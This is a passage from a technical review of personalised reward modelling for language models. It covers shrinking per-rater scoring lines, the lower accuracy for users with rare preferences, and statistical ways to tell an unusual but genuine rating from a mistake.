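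Raj's warning about minorities is still sound. The method shrinks people with few ratings most, so if they come disproportionately from under-represented populations, it replaces more of what is distinctive about those populations with the average. Raj recommends auditing minority raters wherever a decision depends on people who are truly extreme. Such an audit should include separate lines as a baseline to detect harm from shrinkage, because comparing only with the common line would probably make extreme raters seem to benefit. It also has to combine many people who each have few scores, as George and colleagues did with small hospitals.

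PRISM is a mild test of this danger because Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked all participants for the same number of conversations and paid them by the hour. The danger is greater with a commercial chatbot, whose users can stop rating whenever they like.

### Harm ratings, other models and a failed forecast

Raj repeated the test on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans scored the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Unlike in PRISM, where different people scored different answers, a high average here reflects the rater and not the prompts. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children marked the top. Li, Mire and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which people were likely to disagree.

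Shrunk lines reduced the error on these ratings by 9.66% compared with a common line. This is good evidence that people also use rating scales differently outside PRISM. It is weaker evidence for shrinkage itself, because each person gave so many scores that separate lines would probably have done almost as well. The roles of offset and slope also differed from their roles in PRISM. Shrinking either one alone increased the error, and only shrinking both reduced it.

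The smallest gain was 1.21%, on OASST2, a collection of assistant conversations that Raj grouped by author. Raj tried three reward models, built on Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and found a gain with each on both PRISM and PluriHarms.

The worst results came from an experiment that didn't use individual people as raters. In HelpSteer2, people scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the public data don't identify them. Raj therefore treated the five qualities as five "raters". When the reward models were trained on coherence scores, shrinkage raised the error in predicting coherence by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. It lowered the error by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B, and the result for Mistral-Small-22B was too uncertain to show whether the error rose or fell. When the reward models were trained on verbosity scores instead, shrinkage lowered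 the error in predicting coherence by 42% to 43% for all four models.

The two models with the worst results gave very similar scores to all answers, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Raj treats this as a symptom, not an established cause. Having only five "raters" could also have worsened the results, because five values give a very poor estimate of the between-rater variance. These failures show that the procedure can fail badly when the reward model barely distinguishes between answers, but they are little evidence of how it treats people with unusual preferences.

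Raj also derived a formula that predicts the gain from a small pilot. For offsets, the expected drop in squared error is the average of ωτ² over raters, and slopes contribute a similar term. This follows from the two-level model, in which the common line has an average squared error of τ² in the offset and the shrunk line removes a share ω of it. For a PRISM rater with 37 scores, ωτ² is about 103, close to the difference of 107 between the squares of the two errors in the first table.

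Forecasts for four datasets were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gains. One of these is weak evidence for the formula, because its groups were whole Reddit communities with so much data that hardly any shrinkage took place. For a fifth dataset, MultiPref, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. MultiPref records preferences on a five-point scale, so its data are ordinal (the points are ordered but not equally spaced) and violate the assumption of normal errors. This is a serious limitation for reward modelling, because most reward models learn from comparisons, which are also ordinal.

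### Do personal traits explain the differences?

If people who share a trait used the scale similarly, an analyst could shrink each rater toward a group average, as the repaired hospital model does with hospitals of similar size. PRISM offers little support for this. Gender was the only one of Raj's six traits clearly linked to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Knowing everyone's gender would therefore reduce the standard deviation of the offsets only from 10.8 points to about 10.7. It is unclear how Raj measured political orientation, another of the six, because Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues don't list it among their demographic questions.

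*Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) also reports that people differ in how strongly they favour the middle of a slider, and that these habits have little to do with personality. Adjusting for demographic traits is therefore unlikely to remove them.

PluriHarms records much more about its raters, including their moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse. Li, Mire and colleagues found that ten of 13 trait measures significantly predicted harm ratings. Together the traits explained 2.3% of the variance in all ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Much of that variance comes from differences between prompts, so the figures would be larger as shares of the differences between raters, and they aren't directly comparable with Raj's 1.8%.

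But the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. The model had an intercept for each prompt but none for each rater, so it treated 150 scores from one person as if they were nearly independent evidence about that person's traits. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave every rater an intercept in two datasets of harmful-language ratings, with 262 and 1,385 raters. No trait then had a clear effect on its own in either dataset, although an earlier analysis of the smaller one had found such effects. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects strongly toward zero, so this result rules out large effects better than small ones.

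Traits did matter in combination with the text. In the smaller dataset, hateful words raised the offensiveness scores of older raters more than those of younger ones. In the larger one, older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among conservatives, but higher scores among liberals. So traits may reveal more about what people react to than about how generously they score in general. A single line per rater can't represent a reaction to particular words unless the shared reward model's score already reflects it.

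### Better scores and better answers

None of Raj's error figures measures whether people get answers they like better. PRISM participants disagree considerably over answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues estimated how often each model would be the first choice if participants saw it next to three randomly chosen rivals. In the US sample, even the most popular model would win only 45% of the time. But correcting each person's offset and slope would still rank the same answer first for everybody, as long as the slope stays positive.

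Raj ran two experiments on training language models. In the first, a model trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed once it had drifted far enough from its starting point, while one trained on shrunk rewards did not. This is plausible because the size of the slope affects how strongly training changes the model.

In the second experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel comparisons and trained new models on them. Accuracy on new users' comparisons rose by 12.9 percentage points for one model and 8.8 for another. Shrinkage is unlikely to explain this gain. Within one rater's comparisons, a corrected reward with a positive slope gives the same labels as the uncorrected one, and the new users had given no scores that could be used to fit a personal line. The gain may come from replacing noisy human choices with the shared reward model's more consistent ones.

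A later experiment on the same people does test their preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years for blind conversations with four language models. The first was a generic model, the second received a written description of the user, and the third was trained further on everyone's PRISM preferences. The fourth used the version of P-RLHF that builds each user's embedding as a personally weighted mix of shared components. Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the fourth model, with personal training, did only marginally better than the third, with pooled training.

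That small difference could mean that people want much the same from a chatbot, that their tastes changed in two years, or that the method shrank their individual preferences too far. It is also an average over all 530 participants, so a few unusual people could have benefited a lot while everyone else hardly benefited.

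## Do personalised reward models predict rare preferences worse?

In tests on simulated users, most personalised reward models predict rare preferences worse than common ones, and some predict unusual users' choices less accurately than a coin toss would. The evidence from real people is more limited and shows no clear gap. A lack of ratings, a strong prior and a majority that dominates training could each make predictions worse for unusual users, and each calls for a different remedy.

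### Accuracy and support rate

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues measured the gap by comparing accuracy for users with different support rates. A user's support rate is the share of other users who would choose the same answer, averaged over all the user's choices between two answers.

Zhao and colleagues used simulated users in both of their datasets. In Personal-LLM, each prompt has eight answers, each scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model, and prefers the answer with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. Zhao and colleagues created 100 users and called the 15 with the lowest support rates the minority. They drew the weights from such a concentrated distribution that nearly every user relies on a single reward model, so the 100 users amount to about ten types. A minority user is therefore one whose reward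 model tends to disagree with the others, and may well have several near-copies in the data.

In DSP, each prompt has answers in five styles, and each of 500 users always prefers one style. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority are those who prefer the entertainment, literary or plain style, with 5% of users each. A user's support rate is the share of users with the same favourite style.

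Each user supplied 20 comparisons for training. The table shows pair accuracy on held-out comparisons for a single reward, three personalised methods and three remedies. VPL is the user-vector method described earlier, and P-RLHF is the one with a user embedding. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network to predict a user's choices from a few of their earlier ones.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
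|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with regularisation | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Every method predicted the majority's choices better than the minority's. Accuracy was also higher for users with higher support rates. On Personal-LLM, GPO was about 8 points more accurate, and P-RLHF about 5 points more accurate, for users whose support rate was 10 percentage points higher.

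Personalisation can still help the minority a lot. Compared with a single reward model, P-RLHF raised minority accuracy by 14 points on Personal-LLM and 38 points on DSP, while majority accuracy hardly changed. The gap between the groups shrank from 31 points to 19 on Personal-LLM and from 47 to 9 on DSP. This fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which atypical raters gain most when partial pooling replaces one estimate for everybody.

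### What accuracy below 50% means

Random guessing would be correct half the time, so an accuracy of 34% means that the model usually predicts the opposite of what the user wants. Applying the majority's preferences to people who don't share them has this effect.

DSP is simple enough to check this by calculation. Suppose a model ignores who the user is and ranks the five styles by popularity, with academic first, business second and the three rare styles tied. Each test comparison pairs the user's favourite style with one of the other four, chosen at random. For someone who prefers literary answers, the model is wrong whenever the other style is academic or business, which is half the time. When the other style is also rare, the model picks at random and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 25% for the minority and 93% for the majority.

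The single reward has the same pattern in a weaker form, at 31.5% and 78.8%. VPL and GPO were within about two points of the single reward for both groups, so they seem to have learned almost nothing about individual users on DSP. Posterior collapse could explain this for VPL, though Zhao and colleagues don't report testing for it. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on inferring people's values from survey answers, describes such collapse as a known limitation of VPL.

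In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, P-RLHF makes such an error with high confidence. The prompt asked for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt, and the simulated user preferred literary answers. One answer was a rhyming poem and the other a businesslike list. P-RLHF scored the poem 3.77 points lower than the list, which under the Bradley–Terry formula implies a 2% chance that this user prefers the poem. PAFO scored the poem 0.66 points higher, which implies a 66% chance.

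### Group specialists and simpler remedies

PAFO (Pareto fairness optimisation) is meant to help minority users without making predictions worse for the majority. It first trains a P-RLHF model on all users, with some of each user's earlier choices added to the input. Since the majority dominates the data, this model serves as the majority specialist. Further training on minority users alone then produces a minority specialist.

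The last stage combines the specialists into one model by distillation, training a model to reproduce another's outputs. The combined model starts as a copy of a minority specialist and trains on everyone's comparisons. For each comparison, the target is the probability that the specialist for that user's group assigns to the preferred answer. The training loss combines the distance from this target with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Developers need group labels only during training, because the finished model relies on the user's embedding and past choices.

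The minority specialists, which show how much improvement was possible, reached 86.7% on minority users in Personal-LLM and 82.7% in DSP, but their accuracy on majority users fell to 74.5% and 49.4%. The combined model kept majority accuracy slightly above P-RLHF's and achieved 29% of the specialist's minority gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. The Personal-LLM gain is only 14 more correct predictions out of 300, so some of it could be luck. The DSP gain was measured on about five times as many comparisons.

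Reweighting, a much simpler remedy, also helped. It multiplies the loss on minority users' comparisons by a number above one. This raised minority accuracy by 3 points on both datasets but lowered majority accuracy by 2 points on DSP. Regularisation, which penalises differences in how well the model works for different users, raised minority accuracy by 1 point on Personal-LLM and did not raise it on DSP.

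The comparison probably understates how much reweighting can help. Zhao and colleagues tried multipliers of only 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, but giving the two groups equal total weight would take a multiplier of 5.7. They also reported the setting with the best majority accuracy among those that improved fairness, rather than the one that helped the minority most.

### One dissenter among eight

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. It defines a minority user as someone whose choices match a majority vote of all users less than half the time. None of the five most prolific human raters in a dataset of Reddit summaries met this definition, since the majority vote matched 81% to 87% of each rater's choices.

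Their version of Personal-LLM treats eight reward models as eight users. User 8 was the only clear minority user, and the majority vote matched only 33% of its choices. The second column of figures averages the other seven users.

| Method | User 8 | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 40% | 65% |
| One reward for everybody | 35% | 77% |
| User's identifier added to the prompt | 36% | 79% |
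| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| Three similar past choices added to the prompt | 60% | 47% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% |
| A separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |

The single reward scored 35% for user 8, almost exactly what the majority vote would score. VPL's scores match the single reward's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, as they would if VPL had ignored the user.

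Separate models kept user 8's preferences, but P-RLHF kept them only partly. Compared with separate models, sharing data through P-RLHF raised the other seven users' average accuracy by 6 points and lowered user 8's by 14. User 7 gained the most, 15 points, even though the single reward had been second least accurate for them. Shared training therefore doesn't always hurt unusual users, and user 7 may have gained because they still had enough in common with the others.

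GPO did best for user 8 in this study but worst for minority users in Zhao and colleagues' version of Personal-LLM. The two studies used different language models and different simulated users, so a ranking of methods from one may not hold in the other. GPO also fell below 50% for two of the other seven users in this study, which suggests that its errors here had little to do with how rare a user's preferences were.

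### Groups of real users

P-GenRM, a competing method in Raj's tests, provides evidence from real people. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' *P-GenRM* (2026), a language model reads a few of a person's past choices, writes a description of what that person seems to want and scores new answers against that description. The researchers grouped these descriptions by similarity into 50 clusters. On PRISM, each cluster had between 18 and 930 test samples, with a median of 105.

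P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.32% when every sample counted equally and 65.21% when every cluster did. The second figure would have been clearly lower if small clusters had fared much worse. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters, but the standard deviation of 4 points is no larger than chance alone would produce with clusters of this size. A single reward built on a much larger language model scored 63.4% by sample and 60.6% by cluster, so small clusters probably did worse under complete pooling.

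However, a small cluster doesn't necessarily have a low support rate, because its members may describe their wishes in an unusual way and still choose the same answers as everybody else. The clusters also depend on descriptions that the model wrote. If it describes an unusual person as typical, that person ends up in a large cluster, where averaging hides the error.

P-GenRM can also average scores based on the user's own history with scores based on the histories of the most similar users, weighting the two equally. This works like shrinkage toward a group. With eight similar users, accuracy on PRISM rose from 66.7% to 68.1%. With 16 it fell to 64.6%, presumably because the additional users were less similar. Using only the eight similar users' histories gave 57.7%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues don't report how the averaging affected small clusters.

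Personal terms may also add nothing for real users, whether typical or not. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. They fitted this model to PRISM and to 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had supplied a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing the penalty on the deviations didn't make them useful, and neither did keeping only people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons.

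The method can find strong individual preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, personal weights predicted 88% of choices and a single shared set predicted 57%. But the method relies on fixed features from an existing reward model, and Barreto and colleagues found that such features can lack the information that distinguishes users. The planted preferences were differences in those same features, so recovering them doesn't show that the features capture what real people disagree about.

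An average over all users could also hide a benefit for a few. In the simplest version of the model, with one shared direction of preference, about 1% of the fitted users had a negative weight, so the model reversed the population's ranking for them. Eldagla and colleagues did not report whether those reversals were correct, nor did they compare accuracy for common and rare preferences.

### Separating the possible causes

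Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Users with rare preferences may supply fewer or noisier comparisons, and common preferences contribute more to the total training loss. The first reason cannot explain the gap they measured, because every simulated user supplied 20 comparisons and the simulation added no noise to the choices.

Even when all users have equally few ratings, the shortage can still contribute to worse predictions for rare preferences, because shrinkage toward the majority's preference reverses estimates only for users who disagree with the majority. Testing this requires holding rarity fixed and varying the number of ratings per user. Zhao and colleagues varied only how many past choices the model could read, from none to two. Overall accuracy rose, but the relevant evidence would be a narrower accuracy gap between users with common and rare preferences.

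The closest test is Dong, Hu and colleagues' third dataset, P-SOUPS, in which six simulated users have opposing tastes and nobody is in a clear minority. With 1,000 training comparisons, separate models averaged 74% and P-RLHF 55%, close to the single reward model's 50%. With 10,000 comparisons, P-RLHF reached 83% and overtook the separate models. Too little data can therefore pull a shared model toward a common estimate even when no preference is rare.

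Even with more data, P-RLHF predicted user 8's preferences with only 57% accuracy, though it was trained on all eight users' data. A model trained on user 8's data alone reached 71%. These figures appear to come from the runs with 10,000 comparisons, which would give each user more than a thousand.

This result helps to distinguish the effect of a prior from that of a dominant majority. In the two-level model, a prior is worth a fixed number of ratings, so its influence fades as a user supplies more, whereas the majority's share of the training loss stays the same however many ratings everyone gives. After a thousand consistent choices, an ordinary prior should have little effect, so the shared training is the more likely reason for user 8's loss. However, this is one simulated user, and a limited user embedding could have had the same effect.

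With a single pooled reward, as the earlier example of an 80% majority showed, more data doesn't remove the minority's error. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which proposes training for the worst-off group, prove that the error in the reward's parameters for a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the features. Reducing a group's share from 50% to 5% nearly doubles this minimum. The proof doesn't cover personalised models, which can in principle give each group its own reward, but they still share most of their parameters.

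Researchers can test for dominance directly by keeping the data fixed and changing how much each group counts, for example by reweighting. A multiplier of at most 1.3 raised the minority's share of the training weight from 15% to no more than 19%, and accuracy for the minority rose by 3 points. *PAFO*'s minority specialist goes further by finishing its training on minority users alone. On Personal-LLM, it reaches 86.7% accuracy for those users, close to P-RLHF's 89.3% for the majority, without any additional comparisons from minority users.

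Similar evidence comes from training language models on rewards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that normalises rewards separately within each preference group, so that groups with simpler preferences don't dominate. On a film-recommendation task, the method raised average rewards for three language models. A test with randomly assigned groups showed that the benefit depends on grouping people well.

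However, the specialist's result doesn't separate the effect of dominance from that of shrinkage, because training only on minority users removes the majority's influence and also moves the shrinkage target to the minority's average. On DSP, a model that ranked the three rare styles above the two common ones would score 75% for minority users without using any information about them as individuals. Much of the specialist's 82.7% could therefore come from a better target, as in the repaired hospital model.

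Testing the prior's effect separately requires changing only the strength of the penalty on each user's own parameters. Kim and Kim did this for VPL, and Eldagla and colleagues did it for the personal deviations in their model. Weakening the penalty didn't noticeably improve accuracy in either case, but neither study reported results by support rate, so a benefit limited to rare preferences could have gone unnoticed.

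Rare preferences might also be harder to learn for reasons unrelated to their rarity. User 8's separate model scored 71%, against an average of 82% for the other seven users' models, even though each model used only its own user's data. On DSP, the rare styles are always entertainment, literary and plain, so the effects of rarity and style are mixed. The specialist's high accuracy suggests that these styles aren't especially hard to learn, but making the literary style common and the academic style rare would test this directly.

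A single experiment on DSP could separate all these causes, but none of these studies has run it. The experiment would make each style rare in turn, vary the number of ratings per user from a handful to several hundred, and repeat each combination with different group weights and penalty strengths.

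## How can an unusual but correct judgement be told from a mistake?

Researchers who simulate users know what each one prefers, so they can check a model's predictions against those preferences. With real people, they see only the ratings, and a rare preference can look just like an error. To tell the two apart, they need to decide what would make a rating correct, and they usually need more than one rating from the same person.

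### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. As extensions of the designers, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. As sources of evidence, they help establish a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or what a community thinks, such as whether an expression is offensive. As authorities, they make judgements that give developers a reason to act because of whom the raters represent, for example on whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy.

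| Role | What the developer estimates | What a dissenting rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgement | An error, if the designers disagree with it |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | An error, or knowledge that the others lack |
| Evidence about a community | The spread of opinion | One of the opinions to count |
| Authority | The raters' own preferences | Part of what the developer has to estimate |

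Suppose nine raters approve of an answer and one rejects it. If they are judging a medication dose, somebody is wrong, but if they are judging the tone, all ten may be right about what they like. In the two-level model, a developer who wants to know people's preferences estimates each rater's θ_j, and τ² measures real differences between people. For a developer who wants to know a fact, those differences are errors, and even the population mean μ can be wrong if most raters share a misconception.

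Coyne gives authority to a representative group and doubts that a single rater has any, so a fair procedure may count a dissenting preference and still let the majority win. Coyne would also leave style largely to the designers, because it is their product. But a developer who builds a personalised reward model has already chosen to let each user's taste count, so the user's own preference is the right target for that model.

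The raters' role determines which quality checks make sense. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, it said it aimed to match its researchers' preferences, so screening out rater applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time was consistent with extension. Coyne objects when developers treat raters as representatives of the public and then remove them for disagreeing with each other or with the designers.

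### Why one rating isn't enough

People often contradict their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone has a favourite in each pair and picks it with the same probability, that probability would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

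Most dissenting votes can be slips even when some raters really do disagree with the majority. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer A, ten prefer B, and each vote has a 20% chance of being a slip. If each rater votes once, B gets an average of 8 votes from people who prefer it and 18 from people who don't, so a vote for B reflects a real preference only 31% of the time. If the same person votes for B twice, the probability rises to 64%, and after three votes it is 88%. This assumes that the slips are independent, so it helps to hide raters' earlier choices and wait a few days between votes.

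Repeated ratings also make it possible to split the variance. Suppose five raters score how much more they like A than B, from −5 to 5, and later score the same pair again. The table gives two possible outcomes for the second round, with the same five scores distributed differently among the raters.

| Rater | First score | Second score if raters are stable | Second score if raters are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
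| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

The first scores have a mean of 2 and a variance of 10. This variance estimates τ² + σ², the sum of real difference and noise, but we can't work out the share of each from the first round alone. If the variance is all real difference, ω is 1 and the estimate for rater 5 is −3. If it is all noise, ω is 0 and the estimate is +2.

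With two scores per rater, half the squared difference between a person's scores estimates σ². Averaged over the five raters, it is 0.8 in the stable case and 8.6 in the noisy one. The variance of the raters' averages, which estimates τ² + σ²/2, is 8.5 in the stable case and 3.6 in the noisy one. Subtracting σ²/2 gives a τ² of 8.1 in the stable case and a negative number, which becomes zero, in the noisy one. The own-data weight is therefore 0.95 or 0, and the estimate for rater 5 is −2.8 or +2. (Five raters are far too few in practice, but the arithmetic is the same with a thousand.)

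Having raters repeat an identical comparison also prevents their tastes from being counted as noise. A rater who prefers longer answers on some topics and shorter ones on others looks inconsistent across prompts, but not when rating the same comparison twice.

Some repeated ratings suggest that the rater had no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeated ratings and judged that in 25 of them the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 14, they judged that the rater could reasonably have applied different standards at different times, such as seeing a neutral reply about a controversial celebrity as balanced once and evasive later. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, but they show why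 a rater's noise depends on the question as well as the person.

### Consistent mistakes

Consistency tests can't distinguish a person with an unusual but stable taste from one who keeps making the same mistake. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", will pass every such test. To detect this misreading, the developer has to ask about the reasons for a rating.

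*VariErr NLI* (2024) tested a way to tell the two apart. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained each label. Later, each person saw all the labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label is probably a mistake if the person who gave it later rejects it, but may be a valid minority reading if they still accept it.

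*From Ground Truth to Measurement* used these data to compare two definitions of error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error when an error meant departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds when it meant rejecting one's own earlier label. The first figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Still, many apparent errors on ambiguous items were readings that the annotators continued to defend.

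Under the second definition, errors depended much more on who was labelling than on the item, though four people are too few to measure such differences well. The task also concerned meaning rather than taste. An equivalent test for preferences would be to show raters their own choice and reason some weeks later and ask whether they stand by it.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If the target is a fact, statisticians can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the raters' error rates:

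1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true and calculate how common each label is. Then calculate how often each rater gives each label to items of each true kind. These frequencies form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more influence to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

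*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

π_k × P_1(k) × P_2(k) × … × P_M(k),

where π_k is the share of items with label k, and P_m(k) is the probability that rater m would give the label they actually gave if k were true. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality.

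The method can fail badly when raters share a misconception. Suppose three raters check 100 answers for accuracy. Of these, 60 are accurate, 20 contain obvious errors, and 20 repeat a popular myth that only rater 3 recognises as false.

| Answers | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| 20 | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
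| 20 | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

By majority vote, 80 answers are accurate. By that standard, raters 1 and 2 make no errors, while rater 3 wrongly rejects 20 of the 80, an error rate of 25%. In step 3, each of the 20 myths gets a weight of 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.2 for "accurate" and 0.2 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0 for "inaccurate". The model therefore assigns each myth a probability of 1 of being accurate, and further rounds change nothing. In fact, rater 3 made no mistakes, and the other two accepted half of the inaccurate answers.

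A better starting guess wouldn't help, because the false explanation fits the data better than the true one. If raters 1 and 2 each missed half of the 40 inaccurate answers independently, they should have disagreed on about 20 of them, but they never did. Under the model, the observed labels are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times more probable if rater 3 is the unreliable one than if raters 1 and 2 are. More answers of the same kind would raise that ratio further.

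More raters can help if they don't share the misconception. With a fourth rater who also recognises every myth, the true explanation becomes about 30 million times more probable than the false one. This method can't identify a lone expert without some independent corroboration.

When applied to preferences, the method treats unusual taste as unreliability, and may even count a person's vote for one answer as evidence for the other. Suppose a rater disagrees with the consensus on 80% of pairs. They choose A 20% of the time when the "true" answer is A and 80% of the time when it is B, so their vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of B by four. This is sensible if the rater is confused about a fact, but it reverses a clear preference if the rater has authority over the outcome.

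### The surprisingly popular answer

Another way to find a correct minority is to ask people what they expect others to say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outvoted. As a result, "no" got more votes than people predicted on average, and the rule picks the answer that beats its predicted vote.

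To see why this can work, suppose people know that 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't, but don't know which is the case. Everyone's prediction of the yes vote then lies between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% vote yes, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular even though it loses the vote.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two questions put to ideal voters who reason by Bayes' rule. The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The average predictions below follow from their figures.

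| | Voted yes | Confidence of yes voters | Confidence of no voters | Average prediction of yes votes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 67% | 67% | 83% | 81% | No |
| Columbia | 67% | 67% | 83% | 42% | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, yet the correct answers differ. Only the predictions tell the two questions apart.

Across 490 real questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on a set of general-knowledge questions. The rule also helped with pricing art, because people rightly assume that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. When professionals were shown a $100,000 artwork, each had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of them recognised this only 10% of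 the time. The rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The guarantee assumes that the question has a best answer given the available evidence, and that the raters collectively have that evidence. It also assumes that they answer honestly and have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each case. Poor predictions do limited harm, since people who guess an even split only move the result back toward the majority's answer.

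A developer could use the rule to check facts in model answers. A rater who recognises a myth will often expect others to believe it, and the Dawid–Skene model lacked that information. But the rule needs many votes on each question and a prediction from every voter, whereas reward-model datasets usually have only a few votes per comparison.

The rule can't show that a taste is correct. If 20% of raters prefer rhyming answers and everyone predicts 20%, neither preference is surprisingly popular. If everyone predicts 10%, the preference for rhyming answers becomes surprisingly popular, but this shows only that people underestimated how common it is.

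### Removing contested comparisons

Developers of reward models often discard comparisons on which raters disagree. The first release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences*. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students as annotators and removed 15% of the samples because they couldn't agree on a preferred answer.

In the earlier example of an 80% majority, raters pick their own group's preferred answer 90% of the time, and A wins 74% of votes. Suppose three random raters judge each pair of this kind and the developer applies such a filter, keeping only unanimous results. About 42% of the pairs remain, and A wins 96% of those, so the fitted reward gap triples from 1.05 to 3.14. The filter keeps half of the majority raters' votes but only 12% of the minority raters'. Nearly half of the minority votes it keeps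 are for A, the answer these raters usually don't want.

Label smoothing is gentler. It keeps every comparison but trains the model as if each label had, say, a 10% chance of being wrong. In the example, this lowers the target probability for A from 0.74 to 0.69 and the gap from 1.05 to 0.81. The dissenting votes still count, and smoothing can't change which answer wins a particular pair. But it weakens careful and careless labels by the same amount.

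Training a reward model on every annotator's label isn't enough for it to distinguish contested comparisons from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either the majority's choice or all individual choices, then tested whether the size of the reward gap separated contested pairs from agreed ones. On the MultiPref dataset, the models scored 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that also learned a variance for each answer's reward scored 0.62 and predicted people's choices about as accurately as the others.

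### The case for filtering

Much disagreement is noise, and a reward model trained on careless votes learns to reproduce them. In the calculation with 100 raters, 18 of the 26 votes for B were slips. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary users and training only on the most attentive 80%. The best cutoff varies with the users, because it has to exclude poor data while leaving enough to train on.

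*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers the best evidence that a careful filter can find mistakes. It used two reward models together to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With an existing, weaker reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%.

This is a good result if the labels are meant to record a shared standard. It is weaker evidence about individual taste, because new raters would outvote an unusual original rater whether or not the original label was a mistake. For a preference, the relevant test is whether the original rater would give the same label again.

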